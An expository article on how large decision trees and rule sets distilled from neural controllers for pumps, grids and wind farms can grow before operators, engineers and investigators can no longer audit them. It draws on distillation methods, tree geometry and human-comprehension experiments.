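# How large a decision tree or rule set can grow before operators can no longer audit it

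## Distilled controllers and what it means to audit one

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from equipment and decides what that equipment does next, such as when a pump starts, how far a wind farm reduces its output, or which lines are connected at a substation. The measurements available at a given moment are the *state*, what the controller does in response is the *action*, and the *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to every state the equipment can reach. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) writes a pumping policy as a function of this kind. The state contains the volume of water in the tank and the previous decision, and the action is which pumps to run and how much electricity to buy.

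Traditional building controls run on handwritten rules that engineers commission once and rarely update (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026, *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*). A *neural controller* replaces those rules with a neural network, which computes actions through layers of weighted sums. A training program adjusts the weights, often by trial and error in a simulator, until the resulting actions score well. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems, includes one in which such a network switches the pumps of a simulated town's water supply. The network kept the supply more resilient than the default rules based on tank level did. But a person can learn almost nothing about a controller by reading its weights. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) gives this opacity as the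 reason companies rarely deploy learned controllers to balance supply and demand on the grid.

In *distillation*, engineers run a trained network, the *teacher*, record the states it encounters and the action it takes in each, and fit a simpler model, the *student*, to those pairs. The student can be a decision tree, a set of rules or a formula, and it can then run the plant in the teacher's place. Bruninx and colleagues copied their wind-farm controller into trees only two and three questions deep. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) presents a neural controller's policy for a battery as a tree that ends in idle, charge or discharge. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) worked at a larger scale, distilling a network with two layers of 256 neurons, which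 reconfigures a test grid of 14 substations, into a tree with 100 end points.

That tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but it performed better in simulation, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, against 37 for the network. An auditor can examine the tree directly if it runs the grid, but the mismatch matters if the network runs the grid and the tree only serves to explain it, because in more than one test state in five the auditor is then reading reasons for an action that the network did not rank first.

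### One pump policy, written four ways

A small example is an invented waterworks with a single pump, which is either on or off. The state consists of the tank level, the mains pressure and the electricity price. Here is a policy for the pump, written as a *decision tree*.

```
Is the price above €100 per MWh?
├─ yes: Is the pressure below 3 bar?
│       ├─ yes: pump ON     (leaf A)
│       └─ no:  pump OFF    (leaf B)
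└─ no:  Is the tank at least 95% full?
        ├─ yes: pump OFF    (leaf C)
        └─ no:  pump ON     (leaf D)
```

A reader starts at the top test, the *root*, and follows the results down to a *leaf*, which gives one action for one region of states. The number of tests along the way is the *path length*, and the longest path length in the tree is its *depth*. Here every path has two tests, so the depth is two. Each test uses one variable, which makes it an *axis-parallel split*. An *oblique split* would test a weighted sum of several variables, such as the price minus twenty times the pressure.

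The same policy as a *rule list*, which a reader takes from the top, stopping at the first rule that matches:

1. If the price is above €100 and the pressure is below 3 bar, pump on.
2. If the price is above €100, pump off.
3. If the tank is at least 95% full, pump off.
4. Otherwise, pump on.

A *rule set* has no order, and several of its rules may match at once. In this one the pump stays off unless a rule turns it on:

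- Pump on if the price is above €100 and the pressure is below 3 bar.
- Pump on if the price is €100 or less and the tank is less than 95% full.
- Pump on if the pressure is below 3 bar and the tank is less than 95% full.

When pressure is low and the tank is half empty, two of these rules match at any price. Both give the same action, so the overlap is harmless, and the last rule could be deleted without changing any action. When matching rules give different actions, someone has to specify which rule takes precedence. US EPA's *Water network controls* documents a simulation tool in which engineers write IF–THEN–ELSE rules about tank levels and clock times and assign each a priority, with the highest priority winning. People who run water networks have therefore probably seen rules in this form before.

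Finally, a formula. Let *c* be 1 when the price is above €100 and 0 otherwise, let *p* be 1 when the pressure is below 3 bar, and let *f* be 1 when the tank is at least 95% full. Then

*u* = *c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · (1 − *f*),

and the pump runs when *u* = 1. All four versions give the same action in every state. They differ in the work they leave to the reader, and how much work that is depends on what the reader wants to know.

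### Four audits of the same pump

*Tracing one decision* means asking why the policy chose this action in this state. One evening the price is €120, the pressure is 3.4 bar, the tank is 60% full and the pump is off. Two tests give the reason: power is expensive, and the pressure is still high enough to wait. The tree clearly shows that the tank level played no part. To see this in the formula, the reader has to notice that *c* = 1 eliminates the second term.

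Now the pressure starts to fall, and the operator wants to know what the pump will do at 2.8 bar if nothing else changes. It will start. Working this out is *predicting the action in a new state*. It takes much the same steps as tracing, but with no past decision to follow, the reader has to find the path unaided. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for transparency in autonomous machines, also separates the two tasks. Its scale for users puts a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 and a "what would you do if…?" function at level 4.

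*Finding the smallest change of state that would alter the action* takes more reading. From the evening state, the pump starts if the pressure drops by a little over 0.4 bar. It also starts if the price falls by €20, because that moves the reader to the other half of the tree, where a tank at 60% means pumping. Changing the tank level alone never starts it. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs bars against euros, and that weighting has to come from outside the tree. The reader also has to look beyond the path that produced the decision, because the nearest different action may be on a distant branch. The pump tree has only two leaves to compare, but a large tree might have hundreds.

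*Checking the whole policy* means checking whether a statement holds in every state the policy may meet. One such statement is "the pump never runs when the tank is full". Leaves B and C switch the pump off, so they cannot break it, and leaf D applies only below 95%. Leaf A breaks it because nothing on the path to that leaf tests the tank level, so at €120 and 2.5 bar the pump will run even when the tank is full. The fault is fairly easy to miss in the rule list, because rule 3 looks like a blanket ban on overfilling but rule 1 applies before it.

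An auditor could trace a year of decisions without finding this, because low pressure with a full tank is unusual and might take a burst main or a stuck valve to produce. If the layout of the pipes made the combination impossible, the statement would hold in every state the policy could encounter, so an auditor doing this kind of check needs to know something about the plant as well as the tree. Otherwise, the repair is to replace leaf A with a test of the tank level, which gives the tree a fifth leaf.

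Experimenters use similar words for different tasks. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gave participants three tasks: simulation, verification and counterfactual. Simulation is prediction as described here, but verification means checking one recommendation against one set of inputs rather than checking a whole policy, and the counterfactual task asks whether a given change matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed in 2017 that people edit an input until the output changes. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) instead had people predict the output for inputs that were already edited, because this was easier to run at scale. Results from such tests bear directly on tracing and prediction, less directly on the search for a smallest change, and hardly at all on the whole-policy check.

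A policy can also pass all four audits and still be unacceptable. Bruninx and colleagues separate a *transparent* policy, in which people can see the effect of each input, from a *justifiable* one, whose decisions a market expert can defend to the grid company and the wind-farm operator. One of their student models was a sum of curves, each showing the effect of one variable, and heat maps, each showing the effect of a pair. They found by reading it that the controller would keep pushing in the direction of its own forecast error, whatever the grid needed. They replaced that term and kept only effects they could defend. The cost of imbalances rose from €0.36 to €0.63 per megawatt in each quarter-hour, still far below the €3.22 of a farm with no control.

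### Simulatability

These audits require a model to have what is usually called *simulatability*. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Lipton suggests that this person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. A person may be able to do this for a decision tree that is too large to contemplate whole, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. Lipton therefore allows two readings of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single output.

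If every path in a tree has *d* tests, one decision takes *d* tests and the tree has 2^*d* leaves. The pump's tree has two tests per path and four leaves, while a tree of depth ten has ten tests per path and 1,024 leaves. Tracing or predicting a decision requires computing only one output, but checking the whole policy by eye requires taking in the entire model. Searching for a smallest change starts with computing one output and can grow into examining the entire model.

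The grid controller of Dmitruka and Freivalds is a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18, but a single leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples. Most decisions are therefore quick to trace, although anyone auditing the whole tree still has to check the other 99 leaves. Dmitruka and Freivalds judge the tree small enough to inspect directly, but they report no trial with readers and acknowledge that the study lacks formal verification.

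Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective and says only that the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to help someone choose between 100 leaves and 10,000. By this definition, a compact neural network might count as more transparent than a deep tree. Lipton was writing mainly about models that classify or predict, and set learned controllers aside, but the definition extends easily to policies because a policy also turns an input into an output.

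### Three kinds of auditor

How much time is reasonable depends largely on who is reading. The *operator* supervises the plant in real time and can override the controller. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, a definition from an association of industrial plant users, counts the operator's time from when an alarm sounds to when someone must act to prevent the consequences. Waterworks operators may have plenty of time. Kley-Holsteg sets two lower limits for the tank so that, with the pumps not working and demand unusually high, the water should last an hour from one and 45 minutes from the other. Power grid operators may have only seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, gives 24 seconds between the first major loss of generation in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 and the opening of Spain's alternating-current links to France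 and Morocco. Staff had equipment in reserve that would have lowered the voltage, but they switched it by hand and could not connect it in time.

Alarms can also arrive together. The chemical engineers' institution IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood that an operator cannot effectively manage. That leaves less than a minute for each alarm, including the time to read it. An operator under that pressure might trace one decision and perhaps predict the next, but this is an inference from the time available, since none of these sources timed an operator working with a policy. Some control-room work allows more time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers grid operators several plans against overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and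 leaves the choice to them.

The engineer who prepares a controller for deployment works to a project schedule and has to answer for states that have not happened yet, so checking the whole policy is mainly the engineer's task. Zech and colleagues, drawing on two building projects in Austria, recommend testing in simulation first, across seasons, occupancy patterns and faults, but warn that real buildings never behave quite like their models. Simulation also covers only the states that somebody thought to simulate. To be sure about the pump and the full tank, an engineer has to check every leaf that turns the pump on, by reading it or by having a computer do so.

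An investigator working after a fault may have months. The panel on the Iberian blackout had 49 members and published its final report almost eleven months after the event (there is no mention of a neural controller in the briefing on its findings). An investigator of a distilled policy would first trace the decisions that led to the fault, then work out what small difference in the state would have prevented them, and then look for other states in which the same branch could do the same damage. The investigator would start with a few paths and check others from there, and it is hard to know beforehand how much of the policy they would have to read.

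An audit depends on records. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that the event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Winfield and colleagues describe a scale for investigators on which a machine must log its inputs and outputs at level 2, its high-level decisions at level 3 and the reasons for them at level 4. A tree makes level 4 easy to reach, because anyone with the logged state and the exact version of the tree can rerun the tests and recover the path to the decision.

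The roles overlap. Zech and colleagues point out that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort. The person who overrides the controller may therefore also have to explain its failure to tenants or a regulator.

Size matters to all three audits. Lage and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone finding a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as a tree of five, but they say it is unclear whether designers should first cut the number of nodes or the length of the paths. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider their tree of 199 nodes readable and a forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, unreadable. Somewhere in that gap of about three orders of magnitude, or perhaps well below it, people stop being able to do these audits, and probably not all of them at the same size. Which audit fails first as a policy grows, and at what size?

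## Why trees that match a neural controller grow large

A tree often controls the plant badly if it was fitted only to states the network visits. Its first wrong action can lead to a state the network never entered, where the tree has no examples and is likely to go wrong again. According to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a student that errs in a fraction ε of the teacher's states can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over a run of *T* steps. With one error in 10,000 states and a run of 1,000 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound.

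### The distillation loop

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The student runs the plant and the teacher supplies the right answers afterwards:

1. Run the teacher, recording each state and the action it takes there.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree and note the states it reaches.
4. Compute what the teacher would have done in each of those states, and add the pairs to the records.
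5. Fit a new tree to all the records so far, and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in a validation test.

The training records eventually include difficult states that the student tree reaches through its own errors, so the final tree has to cover recovery as well as normal operation.

The fitting step usually works from the root down. A program tries every variable and every threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each side of the split until a side contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. This can easily produce a larger tree than necessary, because the test that separates the actions best at one point may lead to worse splits later. But finding the smallest axis-parallel tree is NP-hard (He and Little, 2025, *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial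 time*), so no known method can do it efficiently in general. He and Little's exact algorithm takes time that rises steeply with the number of tests.

DAgger also treats every wrong action as equally bad. At a waterworks with a half-full tank, starting the pump ten minutes late costs almost nothing, while the same delay with a nearly empty tank could cut off the supply. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore gave each state a weight,

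*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the teacher from then on, *V*(*s*) is the same total when the teacher also picks the first action, and the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is what the worst possible action would cost. They call the general method Q-DAgger and the version for trees VIPER. Before each fit, VIPER redraws the records so that states with high weights turn up more often.

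VIPER and DAgger both produced trees with a perfect score on the video game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as the state. The smallest such tree had 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger, so about nine-tenths of the larger tree was unnecessary for winning. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's tree is smaller probably because the method concentrates on the critical states. They also construct a small artificial problem in which agreement with the teacher is misleading. One policy agrees with the teacher in all but one of the states it visits and earns no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

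So part of a tree's size comes from requiring it to match the network, when it only has to perform as well. But even 769 nodes is a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes VIPER's trees as explainable, because one can always extract the rules behind an action, but describes the deep ones as impossible for a person to simulate.

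### The staircase

Much of the remaining size comes from a geometric mismatch between the tree and the network. With axis-parallel splits, every leaf covers a box with sides parallel to the axes. A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, so the boundary between two of its actions can run at any angle.

Suppose a network controls a pump based on how empty the tank is (*x*) and the price of electricity (*y*), both scaled from 0 to 1. It runs the pump whenever *y* is below *x*, so the pump runs at higher prices as the tank empties. In a square plot of the states, the diagonal *y* = *x* separates the states where the pump runs from those where it doesn't. A tree with a single oblique split, "is *x* − *y* above 0?", reproduces this policy exactly with two leaves.

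An axis-parallel tree has to build the diagonal out of steps. Cut the square into *k* columns of equal width, and cut each column once across, at the height where the diagonal passes through its middle. In every column this leaves two small triangles in which the tree gives the wrong action. Each has two sides of length 1/(2*k*) and so an area of 1/(8*k*²). Adding up both triangles in all *k* columns gives

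error = *k* × 2 × 1/(8*k*²) = 1/(4*k*).

If all states in the square are equally likely, a tree needs 25 columns, and therefore 50 leaves, to reach an error of 1%, and 500 leaves to reach 0.1%. In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg drew this "staircase-like" shape to argue for oblique splits. They noted, though, that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may contain more information, because each of its tests is more complicated.

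Adding variables greatly increases the number of leaves needed. With a third variable *z* and the boundary *z* = (*x* + *y*)/2, the columns stand on a *k*-by-*k* grid and the error is 1/(6*k*). Reducing the error to 1% takes a 17-by-17 grid, which has 289 columns and 578 leaves. With a fourth variable, and the boundary at the average of the other three, the same construction needs 5,488 leaves.

The paths grow far more slowly than the tree. If the tree finds the right column by repeated halving, a decision takes at most 6 tests with two variables, 11 with three and 13 with four.

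These leaf counts come from one construction and are not a proven minimum, since a different arrangement of cuts might need fewer leaves. The 1% error figure also assumes that all states are equally likely. A controller that keeps switching at a boundary may hold the plant close to it, and the same staircase would then be wrong in more than 1% of the states that actually occur.

The same problem arises when the action is a quantity, such as a valve position, because each leaf can give only one fixed value. A tree that copies the rule "open the valve by *x*" in *k* equal steps is off by 1/(4*k*) on average, so it needs 25 leaves to bring the average error down to 1% of the valve's range. With few leaves the steps are coarse. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project on balancing a pole, the tree kept the pole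 up in all 50 test runs but rapidly flipped the direction of the force, whereas the network had pushed smoothly. Such switching causes wear in real equipment.

One way to avoid the staircase is to give the tree better variables. Al-Tamari and Kadour let their tree test the sum of the pole's angle and a multiple of its angular velocity, which turns a diagonal boundary into one split. Their tree was seven tests deep. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this on a larger scale for simulated drones that search a grid for targets. Trees of depth 15 agreed with the network in 78.2% of states when they tested the raw observations, and in 97.9% when they could also test designed variables such as the distance to the nearest target. The reader then has to understand the designed variables, some of which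 are harder to grasp than others.

The drone trees also needed many more tests to gain the last few points of agreement. A tree of depth 10 reached 91.2% agreement. The tree of depth 15 reached 97.9% with about 1,800 tests for each drone, and the tree of depth 20 reached 98.3% with about 2,400 more.

### Copying choices that make no difference

A teacher often has several equally good actions available and picks one arbitrarily, and the student tree has to learn that choice too. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) demonstrate this in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, using a grid of four cells with a goal in one corner, where a tree with a single test can act optimally. At the goal, all moves are equally good. When their teacher broke ties by taking the first action on its list, it usually went left there, an action it used nowhere else. Matching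 it required three different actions, but a tree with one test has only two leaves. When the teacher broke ties at random, DAgger and VIPER found the optimal small tree much more often.

Programs that fit trees do little to limit this growth. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) let their trees have up to 1,024 leaves. They found that a tree for balancing a pole grew far larger than the task required simply because the leaf limit allowed it. Their trees for driving a car out of a valley, another simple task, never exceeded 340 leaves, whatever the limit.

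### Two studies from energy systems

A modest tree was enough for the grid controller of Dmitruka and Freivalds. They fixed its size in advance at 100 leaves, so the result shows how well a tree of that size can do, but not how small it could have been. For training, they kept only states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit, and for each state they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities. The same state could therefore appear with conflicting actions, which makes the tree's 78.3% agreement with the network look less alarming. In 99.9% of test states, the tree's action was among the network's top three.

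Their random forest, a collection of 100 trees that they consider unreadable, decides by combining its trees' answers. It kept the grid running to the end in the same number of episodes as the single tree, but it agreed with the network less often, at 63.3%, perhaps because it averaged over the conflicting actions. The tree's closer match to the network therefore didn't help it complete more episodes. There was little reason to want a close match anyway, because the network was only partly trained and still chose its actions with some randomness, whereas the tree always gives the same action in the same state.

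A run that lasts to the end of an episode counts as a success even if the tree briefly overloads a line, because the simulator allows short overloads. In one scenario, the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its thermal limit. The tree also mostly tests which busbar each piece of equipment is connected to, whereas the network's choices depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded. Dmitruka and Freivalds think operators may find the busbar tests easier to audit, but warn that the tree could generalise poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

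Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, used much smaller trees, with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Their simulated heat pump has five power levels, and the state is the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. They compared full trees, whose paths are all equally long, with uneven trees that grow only at the leaf where the tree differs most from the neural network it imitates. Given enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the network's daily reward than full trees of the same size. That makes sense if the network's policy is simple in most states and complicated in a few, since a full tree can grow only by adding tests to every path. The evidence is fairly thin, because it covers only 14 test days and the rewards are shown only in a chart.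 They also assumed that trees with fewer nodes are easier to read, but did not test this with readers.

### Training a small tree without a teacher

Training a small tree directly on the reward avoids any needless detail that comes from copying a network. Vos and Verwer (2024) did this in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called DTPO. It starts from a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the program runs the current tree, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, shifts the probabilities towards them and fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

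One study compared trees of up to 16 leaves, trained with either DTPO or VIPER, with two kinds of neural network on 17 simulated tasks. A tree beat both networks on four of them. DTPO did better than VIPER where the teacher VIPER imitates had learned badly, and often worse where the teacher was good. Sixteen leaves were enough to balance a pole that starts upright, where DTPO averaged 494 points and the better network 493. When the pole starts out hanging and the controller must first swing it up, the better tree scored 444 and the better network 599.

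Kohler and colleagues explain why another direct approach works poorly. In the version they analysed, the learner builds the tree as it goes, choosing at each step whether to test a variable or take an action. It has only the results of its tests so far, and learning is much harder because the true state stays hidden. On the four-cell grid, the standard Q-learning algorithm found the best one-test tree in 3% of runs, compared with an optimal policy in 50% of runs when it had access to the whole state. On classification problems, where the hidden state does not cause this difficulty, the algorithms consistently found the best tree. Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to stay with imitation or with trees whose structure is fixed beforehand. Their experiments do not cover DTPO, which avoids step-by-step construction by refitting the whole tree to each batch of experience.

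### Which tasks need only a small tree

These studies count size in different ways. A tree of yes-or-no tests always has one more leaf than tests, so each study's count is easy to convert to a number of leaves.

| Task | Leaves | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 2 | perfect score | Bastani and colleagues |
| Cross a slippery 4-by-4 grid | 8 | close to the best score | Vos and Verwer |
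| Swing up a hanging pole and balance it | 64 or 128 | close to the best score | Vos and Verwer |
| Reconfigure a grid of 14 substations | 100 | outlasts the network | Dmitruka and Freivalds |
| Play Pong | 385 | perfect score | Bastani and colleagues |
| Coordinate five drones | about 1,800 per drone | 97.9% agreement | Farooq and Iqbal |
| Make a simulated robot run | 4,879 | 96% of the network's score | Bastani and colleagues |

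Vos and Verwer give two figures for the hanging pole, 64 in their text and 128 in a caption. The rows are not strictly comparable, because some researchers looked for the smallest adequate tree and others reported the one they had. Still, the tasks at the top have some things in common.

One reason a tree can stay small is that few actions matter. The grid controller could choose among 219 actions, but two of them dominated in the stressed states, so the tree mainly had to learn when to use each. The running robot's tree needs many more leaves because each leaf fixes one combination of joint forces, while the robot needs forces that vary continuously.

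Trees also stay smaller when the important variables take only a few separate values. A piece of equipment is on one busbar or the other, so a single test divides those cases exactly, without a staircase of splits. Farooq and Iqbal saw a related effect in their drones. Trees matched the network in 97.9% of states when the drones exchanged messages from a fixed list of 128, but in about 85% when they exchanged continuous signals.

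Keeping the pole upright is easy for a different reason. The right push depends on very little, and the controller can correct a slightly wrong push a moment later. Swinging the pole up requires different behaviour at different stages, so the tree needs a separate set of branches for each stage.

Many plants probably resemble the easy cases in some respects. Pumps and breakers are either on or off, and a heated building responds slowly enough that a brief mistake does little harm. The trees with thousands of leaves in the table come from drones and a robot, while both energy studies limited the size of their trees in advance and tested them on small systems. Dmitruka and Freivalds say that their test grid does not prove the method would scale to a large transmission network. The claim that a faithful tree for such a network would need thousands of leaves is extrapolated from the geometry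 and from other kinds of machine. It is consistent with Vos and Verwer's statement that dtControl, a tool that converts controllers into trees exactly, usually produces trees too large to interpret.

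## Experiments on how people read trees of different sizes

Most experiments on reading trees use *classification trees*. These have the same structure as a policy written as a tree, except that each leaf names a category, such as "mammal" or "high risk", instead of an action. The readers in the studies below were students, computer scientists and paid online participants, and none of the studies set out to recruit plant operators. Following tests down to a leaf is probably much the same work in a control room, but applying any other finding to operators is extrapolation.

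### Eleven trees about animals

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied tree size most systematically, in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They built 11 trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird or reptile, using tests such as whether the animal has feathers, gives milk or breathes. They chose animals because all participants would know enough biology. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and were 2 to 7 tests deep, and some trees had tests with three or four branches instead of two.

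The 69 respondents were researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. All of them answered the first set of questions, and 52 finished all 98. Those 52 included 19 experts with doctorates in data mining and 26 students who had taken at least an introductory course in it. Four of the six tasks had right and wrong answers, and the survey program timed them:

- *Classify*: given a table of an animal's attributes, name the class the tree puts it in.
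- *Explain*: say which attributes would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which are irrelevant if the animal is to end up in a different class.
- *Validate*: say whether the tree agrees with a statement, for example that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe.
- *Discover*: find the property that is unusual for a class, such as being unable to fly for a bird.

| Task | Questions | Mean time per answer | Correct answers |
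|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Classifying an animal is the same work as predicting a policy's action in a given state. The explain task is close to searching for a change of state that alters the action, although the respondents already knew which class to aim for. Validation is a small-scale version of checking a whole policy, and the discover task resembles an engineer's search for a branch that does something odd. The times for the explain task are inflated because each answer took one mouse click for every test on the path, while the other tasks needed only one click in total.

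All four tasks used trees in the same range of sizes, but people got more than a quarter of the answers wrong in the discover task and only about one in forty wrong when classifying an animal. So within this range, the task affected accuracy far more than the size of the tree did.

The 96% for validation is encouraging, but these statements were easy to check. A tree with 11 leaves and seven classes has fewer than two leaves per class on average, and the respondent can ignore the leaves for other classes. In a grid controller like Dmitruka and Freivalds's, with 100 leaves and two dominant actions, a statement about one of those actions could involve dozens of leaves.

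People also took longer to check negated statements than positive ones and made more mistakes on them. Negation had a larger effect than adding leaves or lengthening the path. This is a problem for anyone auditing a plant, because safety requirements are often negative, such as the rule that the pump never runs when the tank is full.

Experts and students differed most in the tasks that people found hard. In the classify task, the experts were right 99% of the time and took a median of 13 seconds, while the students took about two seconds longer and were three times as likely to be wrong. The experts scored 96% in the explain task and 89% in the discover task, compared with 83% and 64% for the students. The two groups performed equally well only in validation. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys of students alone could give biased results. It's hard to say how operators would compare,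 because they know the plant much better than these students knew data mining but may never have used a tree diagram.

### Path length and the number of leaves

Even in a large tree, a person can answer some questions by reaching only a leaf close to the root. The researchers therefore recorded the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer each question. They then compared each person's answers to questions that differed in this depth but involved trees with the same number of leaves and branches.

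Path length had a stronger effect than any other feature of the trees' structure. In the classify task, a longer path made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question feel harder in 16 of 18, but did not affect accuracy. In the other three tasks, accuracy tended to fall as the path grew, but the drop was not statistically significant. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less, and hardly at all when the answer was near the root. The effects of path length and extra leaves were more similar in the validate and discover tasks, where people had to look over more of the tree.

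The order reverses when people judge a tree as a whole. In a separate task, the respondents rated all 11 trees on a five-step scale from very easy to very difficult to comprehend. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), 0.88 with the number of nodes, and 0.57 with depth. Two new measures that take account of the paths to all the leaves did no better than the number of leaves.

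Lage and colleagues left open whether designers should first cut nodes or path length, and the answer therefore seems to depend on the audit. Shorter paths should help an operator who traces single decisions, and fewer leaves should help an engineer who has to understand the whole policy. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top of the tree. The grid controller, with its one dominant leaf near the root, is already arranged this way to some extent.

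The 0.97 needs careful interpretation because it comes from 11 trees and from ratings averaged over 52 people, which removes the disagreement between individuals. It also can't show where a tree becomes unreadable, because none of the trees had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues warn that their conclusions should "be generalised to large trees with caution". They did not consider the small range a drawback, arguing that people rarely use large trees in practice, but distilled controllers are an exception.

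How a tree is drawn can matter as much as its size. The respondents also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points, a coloured diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. These are opinions, and nobody timed people using the plain-text version. Still, an engineer who leaves sensor codes in place of names may lose much of the benefit of pruning the tree.

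### Tables, trees and rules

The survey about animals built partly on an earlier experiment that compared model formats. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested decision tables, trees with two branches at each test, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, which test weighted sums. A *decision table* lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with the outcome for each, and in the version tested, every case matches exactly one combination. Business students who had never worked with any of the four formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

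The students were faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables than with the other formats, and voted the tables easiest to use. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reports that larger models made the students slower, less accurate and less confident, and that logical questions, such as checking a statement, were considerably harder than classifying a case.

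That last result doesn't fit well with the animal trees, where people validated statements almost as accurately as they classified animals, and slightly faster. The subject could explain the difference, since people can guess that birds have feathers but have no such intuitions about the credit applications in the earlier experiment. The students' lack of practice with the formats could also explain it. The less favorable result is probably the better guide for plant audits, at least until the auditors have had some training.

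Tables may also lose their advantage as they grow. A table that lists every combination of three yes-or-no conditions has eight entries, while ten conditions need 1,024 unless some combinations can be merged. Preferences vary with the setting, too. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites an older study in which people working with games preferred trees to tables.

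### Slower before less accurate

Narayanan and colleagues wrote rule sets about aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw observations about an alien, rules for what it liked to eat in different circumstances, and a recommended meal, and had to say whether the meal fitted the rules. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines. The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions.

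The rule sets had two, six or ten lines. Each additional line added 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer in the recipe version and 3.3 seconds in the medicine version, so ten lines took roughly half a minute longer than two. Accuracy changed much less, falling slightly as lines were added. In the medicine version, it rose with the number of new concepts in the rules, perhaps because these made people concentrate.

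In the follow-up, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367. They used rule sets of two, five and ten lines and asked participants to simulate the output, verify it, and judge whether a given change would alter it. This time, each additional line added only about one second to the response time. Nothing they varied in the rule sets had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Two experiments by largely the same researchers, with almost the same materials, found that reading a line took more than three seconds in one and about one second in the other. The designs differed in several ways. For instance, the follow-up's estimate pools three tasks, and every condition appeared exactly three times in its rule set. Whatever the reason for the difference, the time per line is clearly not a constant that can be multiplied by 1,000 to estimate how long it takes to read 1,000 rules.

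Both experiments also varied the number of new concepts, which are terms that a rule set defines and then uses in later rules. A rule set might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", for instance. In the second experiment, each new concept added about six seconds, far more than an ordinary line did. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the researchers wrote out the full condition wherever it was needed instead of naming it. Repeating a condition in several lines had little effect. It slowed people by about two seconds per repetition in the first experiment and by no significant amount in the second.

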